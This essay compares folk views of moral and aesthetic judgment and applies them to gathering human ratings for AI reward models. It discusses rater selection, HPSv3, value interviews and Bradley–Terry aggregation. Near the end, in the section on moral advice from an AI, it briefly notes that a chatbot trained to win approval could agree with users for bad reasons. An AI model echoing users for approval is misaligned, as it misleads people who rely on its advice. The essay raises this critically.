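The combined scores show that students treated moral claims almost like facts and very unlike judgments of taste. In the percentages, however, morality ranks below convention. This is probably because the percentages cover every moral statement, including contested ones, while the scores cover only statements on which a student had a strong view. The scores therefore reflect people's firmest moral convictions better than their moral opinions in general.

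Students also treated the moral statements very differently from one another. In the first experiment, 68 per cent called it true that opening fire on a crowded street is wrong, and 54 per cent said the same about racial discrimination. Only 8 per cent called it true that assisted death is permissible, and only 2 per cent said the same about abortion, although students on average leaned towards agreeing with both statements. Only 13 of the 50 students put all their moral statements in the same category.

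Weak agreement doesn't explain the low figures for taste. The students agreed strongly that Miles Davis was a better musician than Britney Spears, with an average of 5.33 out of 6, yet 79 per cent called this an opinion. 84 per cent said the same about Shakespeare's superiority to Dan Brown. Hume expected people comparing writers as unequal as Milton and Ogilby to forget the idea that all tastes are equal, but most of these students apparently did not.

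However, people who call a statement an opinion may still think that those who reject it are wrong. In 17 of 100 responses to moral disagreement in the first experiment, participants called the statement an opinion but also said that the person who rejected it was surely mistaken.

### Disagreements about beauty

Kant claimed that calling a thing beautiful demands everyone's agreement. Cova and Pain tested this in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* by giving 30 people in Paris short stories about two friends from different cultures. In one, Agathe hears a nightingale and says its singing is beautiful, and Ulrich replies that it definitely isn't. Participants could say that one friend was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to talk of correctness. Other stories concerned facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search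 of Lost Time*, or simple preferences, such as whether Brussels sprouts are good.

People thought that one side of a factual dispute was right and the other wrong. Their answers about beauty did not differ reliably from those about sprouts, and another 30 people answered similarly about ugliness. When 20 more people imagined someone rejecting a work of art they themselves found beautiful, only two said that one side had to be wrong.

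Because a sample of 80 people in Paris is a weak basis for a claim about common sense, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,392 people in 19 countries for *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*. They asked each person to describe something they found very beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said that one of the two was correct and the other was not. Another 41 per cent said both were correct, and 52 per cent said neither was, because such judgments are not correct or incorrect. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. East Asians mostly chose "both", while South Americans mostly chose "neither".

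The wording of the question may affect the answers. If I say I find a painting beautiful and you say you don't, we may both be correctly reporting our own reactions. Cova and colleagues checked this with 214 Americans. Some imagined saying "I find this painting very beautiful" and meeting someone who didn't, while others imagined saying that they thought a distant tower was round and meeting someone who denied it. About 70 per cent said that only one side was correct about the tower, compared with 13 per cent for the painting. When another 103 people imagined saying "This painting is beautiful" and hearing a flat denial, the figure rose to 23 per cent. Some people who believe in correct taste may therefore have been missed because of the "I find" wording, but most people still rejected the idea.

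Andow (2022), in *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, found a less vehement rejection. His participants seemed to think that aesthetic judgments can be correct, although perhaps only relative to the circumstances in which someone makes them. This view is closer to "both are correct" than to "correctness does not come into it", but it still falls short of the universal agreement Kant wanted.

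These results are hard to compare with the moral ones because the stories differ. Cova and Pain wrote about characters from different cultures so that they could identify participants who thought beauty varied by culture. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues had found that cultural distance also makes people more willing to say that both sides of a moral dispute can be right, a result that FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism* lists as successfully replicated. A comparison between morals and beauty is fair only if the people who disagree are equally distant culturally in both cases. Goodwin and Darley's experiments allow a better comparison, since the same students answered the same questions about both.

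### What people say and how they argue

People who say there is no disputing about taste still argue over films, consult critics and criticize how others decorate their homes. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, hold that this contrast between what people profess and what they do has puzzled philosophers since Hume. The surveys confirm what people profess but don't test what they do. Someone can sincerely reject racism and still pass over job applicants with black-sounding names, and a questionnaire about her beliefs would not detect this.

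This is a good objection to any claim that Kant's problem has gone away, but arguing about taste doesn't prove that people secretly believe some tastes are correct. Cova and Pain describe a group of friends, some of whom don't laugh at a pun because they missed the double meaning. The others can explain it and get a laugh without supposing that the pun is funny for everyone. Similarly, people may argue about paintings because they hope to share a pleasure by pointing out what a friend has overlooked.

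Talk of good and bad taste is also ambiguous. Cova and colleagues suggest that people call enjoying a racist joke bad taste, even if the joke is funny, because of what the enjoyment reveals about someone's character. This resembles srconstantin's view that tastes show a person's priorities. If Cova and colleagues are right, some of what looks like belief in aesthetic truth is moral criticism of people for their tastes.

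People's behavior would be better evidence. Researchers could test whether someone who says taste has no correct answers will still pay for an expert's opinion of a painting she has already seen, or change her own rating after reading it.

### More like facts or more like preferences

Most of these studies make people choose whether a moral claim is a matter of fact or of preference, so participants who think it is partly both can't say so. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, let people express both. They showed 68 adults 72 claims (a third factual, a third moral and a third about preferences) and asked them to rate how much each claim was about facts, about morals and about preferences, on three separate scales from 1 to 6.

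People rated factual claims 5.46 on average for being about facts, and preference claims 5.68 for being about preferences, with very low ratings on the other scales. Moral claims averaged 4.82 for being about morals, 4.21 for being about preferences and only 2.11 for being about facts. The researchers found the same pattern with a different set of moral claims, so the choice of examples probably doesn't explain it.

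This result is compatible with Goodwin and Darley's, although it looks like the reverse. Someone could rate "Eating meat is wrong" as strongly about preferences because many people treat what to eat as a matter of preference, and still believe that meat eaters are making a mistake. Theriault's participants were also fairly liberal on social questions, and the researchers designed some claims to divide opinion, whereas Goodwin and Darley's second stage concentrated on strong convictions. Theriault and Young (2018) draw the more cautious conclusion that forced choices can make morals, facts and preferences look more distinct than people take them to be.

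Other recent work also finds less belief in moral objectivity than the early scores suggest. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, participants saw moral progress, knowledge and error as less objective than their scientific counterparts, and as no more objective, or only slightly more, than those involving conventions and personal preferences. Philosophers and philosophy students answered much the same way. Pölzler argues that even the early studies, properly interpreted, show that people are pluralists, who think some moral questions have objective answers and others don't.

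But Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, found high rates of objectivism about harmful actions after changing the usual design. Among other changes, they varied how well an alien in the story could understand the harmful action. People may excuse a dissenter who doesn't grasp what is happening to the victim, and a researcher can easily mistake this for relativism.

### What participants thought the question meant

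Bush and Moss (2020) make a more basic objection in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, that most participants are not answering the question the researchers meant to ask. Goodwin and Darley had asked their students to explain each disagreement, and threw out 7 of 102 answers because the student had imagined a different situation, such as police officers firing into the crowd to stop a criminal. Bush and Moss reread 100 of the explanations and judged that only about 41 per cent clearly attributed the dispute to a difference in moral views, while 44 per cent attributed it to something else and 15 per cent were unclear. Their standard was strict, since they counted the remark that the other person had "misplaced his or her conscience" as unclear, but many of the answers would fail even a looser standard.

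James Beebe asked people about a factual disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his twenty-first birthday. Caesar either did or didn't, yet 45 per cent of American participants said that both sides could be correct, as did about half of those in China, Poland and Ecuador. Hardly anyone can believe that the past depends on who is describing it, so participants probably meant that either side might turn out to be right, since nobody knows. In an earlier study, a child who was asked about two people disagreeing over why a dog had left its food said that both could be right "because there's no way to know for sure".

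The same misreading could inflate apparent relativism about abortion, where people are often unsure or know that others disagree. It could also explain why agreement affects the results so much. *Moral objectivism in cross-cultural perspective* (Beebe et al., 2015) found that the level of agreement in society affected whether Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants treated a moral claim as a matter of objective fact. This correlation fits two explanations. Some participants may have taken "objective" to mean something like "widely agreed" or "settled". Others may have understood the question and used agreement as evidence, as a person might conclude that a car was red because several witnesses agreed that it was.

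Putting the word "objective" in the question doesn't help. When Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective, 23 described something closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has different views of what is moral. Others said it meant being unbiased, which is a valid meaning of the word but not the one philosophers intend. One of the two coders found three answers that matched the philosophers' meaning, and the other found none.

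Philosophers use "objective" to mean different things. A moral truth could hold for everyone and still depend on human minds, or it could be independent of minds and apply differently in different places. Zijlstra (2019), in *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement*, found that ordinary beliefs about moral objectivity divide into three dimensions. People who believed more strongly in universal moral truth were more punitive towards those who broke norms, while people who believed more strongly in independent moral truth were less so, a difference that a single objectivity score can hide.

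Some participants may have no settled view to report. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which people higher in openness to experience were more likely to say that neither side of a moral dispute had to be wrong, but this could be a settled view that is more common among such people. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), people's answers changed when they responded in whatever way they thought would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. This shows that people know which answer sounds tolerant, but not that their own views are unsettled. In another experiment in the same paper, simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect on their answers, so there is little sign yet that a wish to look good distorts ordinary surveys.

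These objections make it unsafe to say what percentage of the public are moral objectivists, but they matter less for the contrast between the tower and the painting, since the same wording produced very different answers and nobody was certain of the tower's shape either. The contrast between robbery and Sinatra also holds up fairly well. A misunderstanding could produce it only by affecting moral claims and taste differently. The most obvious misunderstanding, that people imagined special circumstances in which robbery is excusable, would make morality look less objective than people really think it is.

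### "Tasty", "beautiful" and "wrong"

Ordinary speech is evidence that doesn't depend on how people understand the word "objective". Suppose two people try the same olives. One says "These are tasty" and the other says "No, they aren't." They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to be mistaken. If so, this is a faultless disagreement, which is hard to explain.

The simplest explanation is that "tasty" means "tasty to me". Cova and Pain compare such words with "on the left", which has no definite meaning until we know whose left is meant. On this reading, both guests are right, but it is unclear what the second one is denying. Two people who face each other and argue about whether the door is on the left will stop once they notice their positions. The guests already know that each of them is tasting with their own mouth, and they may keep arguing anyway. If "tasty" instead names a quality the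 olives have no matter who eats them, the guests do contradict each other, but one of them must be wrong.

Two other accounts try to explain how the guests can disagree without either being wrong. On an expressivist account, they are voicing conflicting attitudes, so neither has said anything false. But the expressivist has to explain why "If the olives are tasty, Ann will finish them" makes sense, since it doesn't voice a liking for olives. On a relativist account, suggested by Kölbel's talk of judge-dependence, the guests are considering the same claim, which is true for one judge and false for the other. The relativist then has to explain why anyone would deny a claim that is true for the person who made it.

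"Beautiful" and "wrong" can go through the same tests as "tasty":

- **Finding.** "I find the olives tasty" and "I find the painting beautiful" are both natural, while "I find the tower round" is odd. "I find the joke wrong" is possible, but most people would say that they think it is wrong.
- **Experience.** "The olives are delicious, but I haven't tried them" sounds strange, and so does "The car park is ugly, but I've never seen it, even in a photograph." "The joke was wrong, but I wasn't there" is unremarkable.
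- **Retreat.** A guest who says "Well, they're tasty to me" has ended the argument at little cost. "Well, it's beautiful to me" also ends it, though it may sound like giving ground. "Well, it's not wrong for me" sounds like a claim to special permission, and the colleague with the stammer could reasonably ask where the man got it.

"Beautiful" therefore behaves mostly like "tasty", while "wrong" mostly does not. This agrees with the surveys, but the tests don't measure objectivity directly. Calling an unseen building ugly may sound odd only because the speaker isn't in a position to know, as Hanson would argue. The results of the retreat test may reflect what is at stake, because "to me" is a poor answer to someone who has been hurt, whether or not the verdict is objective.

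The grammar of aesthetic judgments is weak evidence that people consider beauty objective. Some realists point out that we say "This painting is beautiful", which describes the painting, when we could say "I love this painting." Cova and Pain answer that "This ice cream is yummy" has the same form, and few people think there are facts about yumminess that bind everyone. They add that "beautiful" may be more informative than "I love it" only because it specifies the kind of pleasure.

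### What common opinion can settle

Even if half the world thought that two people who disagree about what wine Caesar drank could both be right, there would still be a fact about what he drank. Likewise, if moral facts don't depend on observers, they don't depend on whether people think both sides of a moral disagreement can be right. Even if beauty consists in pleasing suitable observers, it depends on whether a thing pleases them, not on their theories about beauty.

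Some realists about beauty argue from common opinion. They claim that ordinary people treat aesthetic judgments as correct or incorrect, and that the existence of real aesthetic facts best explains this. Cova and colleagues' figures weaken the first claim, at least if it is about what people say they believe. The figures don't refute realism. They don't establish a rival view either, because people in different regions split differently between the answers "both are correct" and "neither is".

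Experts don't settle the question either. Hanson notes that realism about morals is more popular than realism about beauty. In a survey of philosophers that Cova and colleagues cite, 26 per cent of specialists in aesthetics called aesthetic value subjective, compared with 46 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may have understood something the others had missed, but it may also be that people who already believed in aesthetic truth were more likely to take up the subject, or that the specialists influenced one another.

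Researchers have mostly surveyed people about who is mistaken in a moral disagreement, and hardly ever about who owes whom a reason. A woman may think that neither side need be mistaken about assisted death and still expect a hospital that refuses her father's request to explain why. Goodwin and Darley came closest to studying justification when they asked students what their moral beliefs rested on. In the first experiment, students who cited none of three grounds (a divine being, what every good person believes, and what society needs to survive) averaged 1.5 on the objectivity score for moral claims, while those who cited all three averaged 2.81. Seeing more grounds for a belief may make it seem more objective, or people who already think it objective may look for more grounds.

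A survey about justification could test whether people expect reasons because of the kind of judgment, moral or aesthetic, or because of what someone does with it. It would describe a disagreement and vary what the people in it do. Participants would say whether a guest owes anyone reasons for disliking a car park, for having it pulled down, for disapproving of a joke, and for dismissing the man who told it.

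Public expectations matter more here than they do on the question of status, because what people can fairly ask of one another depends partly on what they have come to rely on. But expectations don't settle the question. Many people in 1930s Alabama would have seen no need to give a same-sex couple reasons for refusing to let them marry, but the couple would still have been owed reasons.

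## Whose judgments to collect, and when to rely on another's word

Most AI systems that learn from human judgments get verdicts without the reasons behind them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a funny speech about a colleague who stammers and is changing jobs. The chatbot writes one draft that imitates the stammer and another that teases him about his terrible coffee. The company training the chatbot wants people to say which draft is better, so it has to decide whom to ask and what to ask for.

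If moral judgment is a bare liking, the company should collect quick comparisons from as many kinds of people as it can reach. Nobody needs training, and "I just don't like it" is a complete answer. The company would learn how many people enjoy each draft, but not whether those who enjoy the imitation are mistaken, because on this view a liking can't be mistaken.

If moral judgment is a cultivated taste, the company should look for people who judge well, give them time and let them change their minds. Ten careful verdicts might be worth more than a thousand hurried ones. If moral judgment is a reasoned verdict, the company should also ask for reasons and check them against other cases. For example, an annotator who rejects the first draft because it humiliates the colleague should also reject a speech that imitates a limp. One good argument could then outweigh any number of votes, just as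 one person who finds a gap in a proof outweighs everyone who missed it.

The evidence about how people judge suggests that recognising cruelty takes both trained sensitivity and reasoning, so it is worth collecting reasons as well as the verdicts of practised judges. People seem to make up some of their reasons after judging, as they do in the case of Julie and Mark, so the company should use reasons to test verdicts, not as a record of what produced them. Quick comparisons are good enough for some questions, such as whether users want a long speech or a short one.

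### Hume's critics as raters

Hume's five marks of a true critic were delicacy, good sense, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice. A company could turn most of them into a procedure for choosing and preparing raters.

To test delicacy, the company could hide one demeaning remark in a long, friendly speech and see which candidates notice it. To give raters practice, it could discard their first hundred verdicts and have them judge important cases twice. Before they start, it could show them speeches ranging from vicious to kind, so that a tactless one doesn't look good merely because the last one was worse. It could reduce prejudice by hiding which model wrote each draft and by checking whether a verdict changes when the colleague has a foreign name. It needn't worry much about unrelated sources of disgust, such as a bad smell in the office, since they seem to have little or no effect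 on moral verdicts. Good sense is the hardest mark to test. The company could ask raters what a speech was meant to achieve, but whoever grades their answers needs good sense too.

This procedure would exclude anyone who can't afford to read a speech twice, probably including most people paid a few cents per rating. If the company also required concern for other people, the sixth mark that moral judges seem to need, it would be choosing judges partly for their moral views.

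Requiring freedom from prejudice is awkward for a different reason. Critics lose little if a poet's brother stands aside when they judge the poem. The same rule would exclude people who stammer from rating jokes about stammering, because they have a stake in the answer. But they know better than anyone what such a joke does to a person who has to sit through it. A company that excluded them would gain impartiality but lose delicacy. It would do better to include them and ask every rater to consider everyone the speech affects, as Hume's general point of view requires.

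If Hume was right that nearly everyone can learn to correct their moral feelings, a company collecting moral judgments should spend more on training raters and less on screening them out.

### How HPSv3 got its judges

Developers of image models already select judges for their taste. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built HPSv3, a reward model that scores pictures by how good they look and how well they fit a written prompt. Twenty professional artists first chose the better picture in each of 600 pairs, with what the researchers call an 80 per cent convergence rate. Anyone who wanted to become a rater then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from the 600.

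Someone who guessed would pass this test about once in 170 attempts, so it screens out people who aren't looking. But if the convergence rate means that a typical artist agreed with the settled answer 80 per cent of the time, a typical artist would fail more than a third of the time. The test also has no independent check like the key at the bottom of the wine cask. A candidate who differs from the artists on five pairs fails whether she missed something or has a different and equally good taste.

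Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair in the main collection. The guidelines told them to weigh detail, artistry and other qualities, and then "choose the one you prefer". So the researchers were asking people they had selected for taste what they preferred. In two examples they give, raters took an average of about ten seconds and six seconds. Hume would have wanted them to look a second time.

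Of the newly annotated pairs, the researchers kept for training only those with a confidence score of at least 95 per cent. This removed pairs on which the raters were badly split, though the score isn't simply the share of raters who agreed, since a pair on which eight out of nine agreed scored 98 per cent. The newly annotated pairs made up 652,000 of the 1.52 million in the training set. Most of the rest came from older collections of preferences and from choices people had made while using Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

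Average agreement between raters was 76.5 per cent in the new collection, up from 59.9 per cent in its predecessor. Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign of reliable annotation. They may be right, but agreement also rises when raters resemble one another or when the choices are easy, such as between a good photograph and the output of an old model.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that unconventional tastes would show up in the disagreements that the filter discards. They add that nearly 89 per cent of the raters were between 18 and 40. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, whereas polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. When a prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit image, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a conventional one that didn't. These scores suggest that the model favours conventional beauty even when a user asks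 for something else. They don't show that the choice of raters caused this preference, because more than half of the training pairs never went through the 95 per cent filter.

A similar filter would probably do more harm in a collection of moral judgments. It would keep plenty of cases like firing into a crowd and drop most cases like assisted death, so the model would have the fewest examples on the questions where people most want advice. The company would also need moral experts in place of the twenty artists, and people who disagree about assisted death are unlikely to agree on who those experts are.

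### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection, which applies however well a company chooses its raters. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It can mean that a person tends to choose one of them, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. Preference is a very thin concept, in the sense in which philosophers call "wrong" thinner than "cruel". The paper argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, which are richer.

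They propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. An annotator comparing the two speeches first evaluates each in several ways, for example as funny, kind or helpful. Each evaluation can be complicated. To judge whether a draft is helpful, she has to work out what the user is trying to do and whether the draft would help him do it. She then commensurates, which means weighing these evaluations against one another as far as she can. Finally, she picks a draft.

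A comparison records only the last stage of a judgment, the choice itself. Two annotators may both prefer a speech that jokes about coffee to one that mocks a stammer, the first because the mockery is cruel and the second because she finds the coffee jokes funnier. If the next user wants a speech that imitates a limp, and the result is hilarious, the two will probably disagree, and no one could have predicted that from their earlier choices.

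The middle stage can also fail. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. A reward model that gives each option a single score can't represent this, since two scores are either equal or one is higher.

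Haidt might say that the annotator comes up with her values and reasons after choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists deny reasons usually cause actions, but they reply that reasons can still justify actions, and that an AI system should look for justified grounds on which to act. This is a good reply if the aim is a system that acts well, but not if the aim is only to predict people's choices. Their three-stage approach is still a proposal, and its value depends on whether systems built this way extend human judgments to new cases better than ordinary reward models do.

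The criticism applies to aesthetic preferences as well as moral ones, since their examples of values include beauty and humour. But asking annotators for reasons should help more with moral judgments. If an annotator says that a speech humiliates someone for something he can't control, the company can apply that reason to other cases, such as mocking a limp or a lisp. If Sibley was right about grace, the curve that an annotator says makes one drawing graceful may not make the next one graceful.

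### Interviews and a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect values directly. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to something else. For example, a woman booking a restaurant to see an old friend may want a place that is open and where they can talk intimately. Being open is just a practical requirement, but intimacy is a value because it reflects what she wants the friendship to be.

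Their participants each picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion wants to know what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third is about which weapons the January 6 rioters used. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider when it answers. If a participant offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what somebody they admired would pay attention to. It wrote up the answers as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct. One such item was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The researchers report that 97 per cent of participants ended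 up with a card, including some who had started with slogans.

The researchers couldn't tell from the cards alone which value should guide an answer, so they also built what they call a moral graph. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value made the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by capturing what was really important about it or by balancing it against other concerns. When a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. A participant who judges value B wiser than value A therefore also adds to value C's score, if others judge C wiser than B.

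The study involved 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, who typically spent 15 minutes on it. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

In the most interesting result, people with relevant experience seem to have gained influence without anyone appointing them or excluding them for having a stake in the question. The researchers identified conversations in which a participant said that she had had an abortion or considered one. The value that came up most often in them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as votes accumulated, though it fell slightly in a simple vote count. HPSv3's makers, by contrast, had to decide in advance whose taste was good. But this result concerns one value in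 one scenario, so it might not hold in general.

The participants' satisfaction is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a sympathetic interviewer can leave people feeling well represented whatever happens to their views. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the researchers had it make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been voting partly for a good story, a bias that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A good check would be to tell each story in both directions. If people also approve when the character moves from the supposedly wiser value back to the other, the arrows are poor evidence of which value is wiser. The study only collected values and left training for later, so it doesn't show that a model trained on such a graph gives better answers.

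### Taking someone's word for beauty

A model that learns from verdicts alone is much like a person who takes other people's word for everything. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which here means accepting what someone says without knowing their reasons. This is usually fine. If a friend says a concert starts at eight, you can believe her and tell other people. But if she says the music is beautiful and you have never heard it, something seems wrong with telling others so on her word alone.

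Richard Wollheim turned this reluctance into what he called the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can pass from one person to another only "within very narrow limits" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, 2024). Wollheim said explicitly that moral knowledge is different. Photographs are one exception to his principle. There may be others, since people seem much more willing to take someone's word for the beauty of a landscape or of a performance that nobody can see again.

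Robert Hopkins distinguishes two forms of pessimism about aesthetic testimony. According to unavailability pessimism, another person's word can't give you aesthetic knowledge at all. A crude relativist might say this, since what is beautiful by the critic's standards may not be beautiful by yours. According to unusability pessimism, the critic's word can give you knowledge, but some further norm forbids you to settle the question that way. Similarly, a juror who reads a reliable report of a confession that the judge has excluded may know that the defendant did it, but she isn't supposed to use that knowledge.

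Unusability pessimists need to explain where such a norm could come from. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, suggests that appreciating art is like playing a game. A climber tries hard to reach the top of a rock, but she does it for the climbing. Likewise, we try to judge a painting correctly because trying makes us look closely, compare and reconsider, and this activity matters more to us than having the right answer. On this view, someone who adopts a critic's verdict gets an answer but skips the activity that made it worth seeking.

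Nguyen's main example is Brandon, who visits museums only with an audio guide. Brandon looks where the guide tells him to look, and he accepts its verdict only after seeing for himself the qualities it describes. He satisfies the acquaintance principle, yet his life with art seems to lack something, because he never decides what to look at or forms his own interpretation. We therefore want more than first-hand experience from people who judge art.

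Nguyen's earlier paper *The uses of aesthetic testimony* also describes cases in which relying on experts seems fine. A rich man stares at a Turner for a long time and sees no beauty in it. It would be ridiculous for him to hang it in his bedroom for life because art historians admire it, but sensible to buy it on the same evidence for visitors to a small museum he runs. Similarly, a parent who can't hear anything worthwhile in rap may reasonably pay for a child's rap lessons because a music professor says that rap is a valuable form. All three cases involve aesthetic judgment, but only the man choosing a painting for his bedroom is supposed to enjoy the art himself.

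### Taking someone's word for right and wrong

Moral testimony can seem odd too. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?*, an essay in a St Andrews student journal, gives the example of Jenny, who can simply believe a friend who tells her that ten dollars will buy five mosquito nets. But if the friend tells her that she morally ought to give the ten dollars, and she believes it only because the friend said so, many people feel that something is missing.

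Alison Hills thinks that someone who only takes another person's word that an act is wrong lacks moral understanding. The missing element can't be first-hand experience, because people condemn acts they have only heard about. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain why, follow other people's explanations, and draw the right conclusion herself in similar cases. Hills thinks these are skills that people acquire through practice. Without them, a person may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and she can't justify it to anyone else. Hills later extended this account to art, arguing that taking a critic's word leaves a person without aesthetic understanding.

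Testimony still has value. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that it gives us reasons even for feelings of approval and disapproval. Suppose Wei, who is very reliable, says he saw someone do something wrong. You have more reason to disapprove than if he had merely said he saw someone do something. You would have less reason if Wei were less reliable, so his word must give you some reason. Wodak makes the same argument about a friend who calls a song beautiful.

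The St Andrews essay calls the first comparison bizarre, since nobody would disapprove of a person for doing "something". The objection is fair, but the comparison between more and less reliable witnesses doesn't depend on the first one. If Wodak is right, another person's word carries some weight in both morals and art, so people must have some other reason for being reluctant to defer.

### One reluctance or two

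The St Andrews essay concludes that the two problems are analogous but haven't been shown to have a single source. That seems right, although they overlap. Someone who only repeats verdicts, whether about paintings or promises, doesn't understand them and won't know how to judge a new case.

The difference is how much it matters to get the answer right. Nguyen imagines that philosophers settle all the major moral questions in one convincing book. He thinks we might be relieved, and he would want his students to read it. If literary scholars published an analysis that conclusively answered every question about Joyce's *Ulysses*, he would be sad and wouldn't want to read it. Hills also thinks we have stronger reasons to rely on moral testimony than on aesthetic testimony, because we have more reason to want our moral beliefs to be correct.

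The speech about the colleague shows why. Suppose the user can't see what is wrong with imitating a stammer, but a friend whose judgment he trusts says it would be cruel. The user should leave the imitation out even if he doesn't yet understand why, because if the friend is right, it will hurt the colleague. If the same friend admires a painting that doesn't move the user, the user has no comparable reason to hang it in his bedroom.

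The museum and the rap lessons fit this explanation. Deferring is more reasonable when a mistake would hurt someone else, and less reasonable when the point is to judge for oneself. Most moral verdicts put other people at risk, while most verdicts in galleries are made for the sake of judging, but a town choosing a design for a car park has good reason to listen to architects. So the difference between moral and aesthetic deference seems to depend largely on what people do with a verdict, as the difference in justification did.

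Some philosophers see the contrast differently. Julia Driver has argued that we demand less independence in aesthetic judgment than in moral judgment, and Robert Howell that we demand the same in both. It is also unclear how much we could infer from the reluctance to defer about the status of moral and aesthetic verdicts. Sarah McGrath has argued that our unwillingness to defer to moral experts challenges moral realism, because people who were simply trying to get the facts right would defer. But if Nguyen is right about art, people can refuse to defer on questions that have correct answers, just as someone doing a crossword doesn't look up the solution.

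### Moral advice from an AI

A chatbot's moral verdict is also a kind of testimony, at least for the person who relies on it, and a reasonably reliable chatbot may be more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. If the user asks whether his speech is acceptable and the chatbot says that the imitation is cruel, he has reason to reconsider, and he loses little by dropping a joke. If the chatbot says that the imitation is fine, he should be slower to rely on it, because the colleague will be hurt if it is wrong.

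Users also have trouble finding out how reliable a chatbot's moral advice is. People can judge a doctor partly by whether her patients recover. But agreeing with a critic about works you both know may show only that you have similar taste, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Likewise, a user who trusts a chatbot because its moral verdicts usually match his own has learned only that they agree, and a system trained to produce answers that people approve of could agree with him for bad reasons.

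The form of the advice also matters, because "Don't say that" may rescue one speech but won't help the user write the next one. Some philosophers compare deferring about art to giving a child a calculator for her sums, and Hills's account suggests that a person who asks for a moral verdict every time runs a similar risk. If a chatbot points out that the room would be laughing at something the colleague can't control, the user has a reason he can check and use again. Klingefjord and colleagues tried a version of this in which GPT-4 picked values cards to guide each reply to a parent whose child didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. Readers of the conversation could see which card had shaped each reply and disagree with it.

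Users need reasons when they have to answer to someone else. A manager who fires the man who mocked a colleague owes him a reason, and "a chatbot called the joke wrong" isn't one, even if the chatbot was right.

Relying on an AI system also differs from relying on a friend because many other people may rely on the same system. Guo and colleagues worry about "reversed alignment", in which people who use image generators gradually adopt the generators' built-in tastes. Their experiments tested what models produce and how reward models score it, so the effect on people is a conjecture. The main loss with pictures would be variety, but with moral advice the effect could also spoil the data for later systems. A company that asked the public to rate a new chatbot's moral answers would partly be collecting the old chatbot's opinions.

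## Combining judgments that conflict

People who form their opinions independently still disagree, and a company that trains one chatbot on their ratings has to combine them into one set of scores. Most reward models do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. The choice of formula affects whose judgments prevail, even though it looks like a technical matter.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

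The model assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a gap of 2.2 makes it 90 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

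Suppose the company has two drafts of the speech for the departing colleague. Draft A is full of puns, and draft B tells a story about his first day. Seventy per cent of raters like puns and choose A nine times in ten, while the other 30 per cent choose B nine times in ten. The pooled rate for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent. To match it, the model needs a gap of ln(0.66 ÷ 0.34), which is also about 0.66. But each rater's gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of A for the first group and B for the second, so the model has learned a mild preference for puns that none of the raters has.

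The scores would be the same if every rater chose A 66 per cent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal whether raters fall into different types, and that raters would have to rank three or more. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons from each rater are enough under certain conditions, and that the time a rater takes to answer may also show how strong a preference is.

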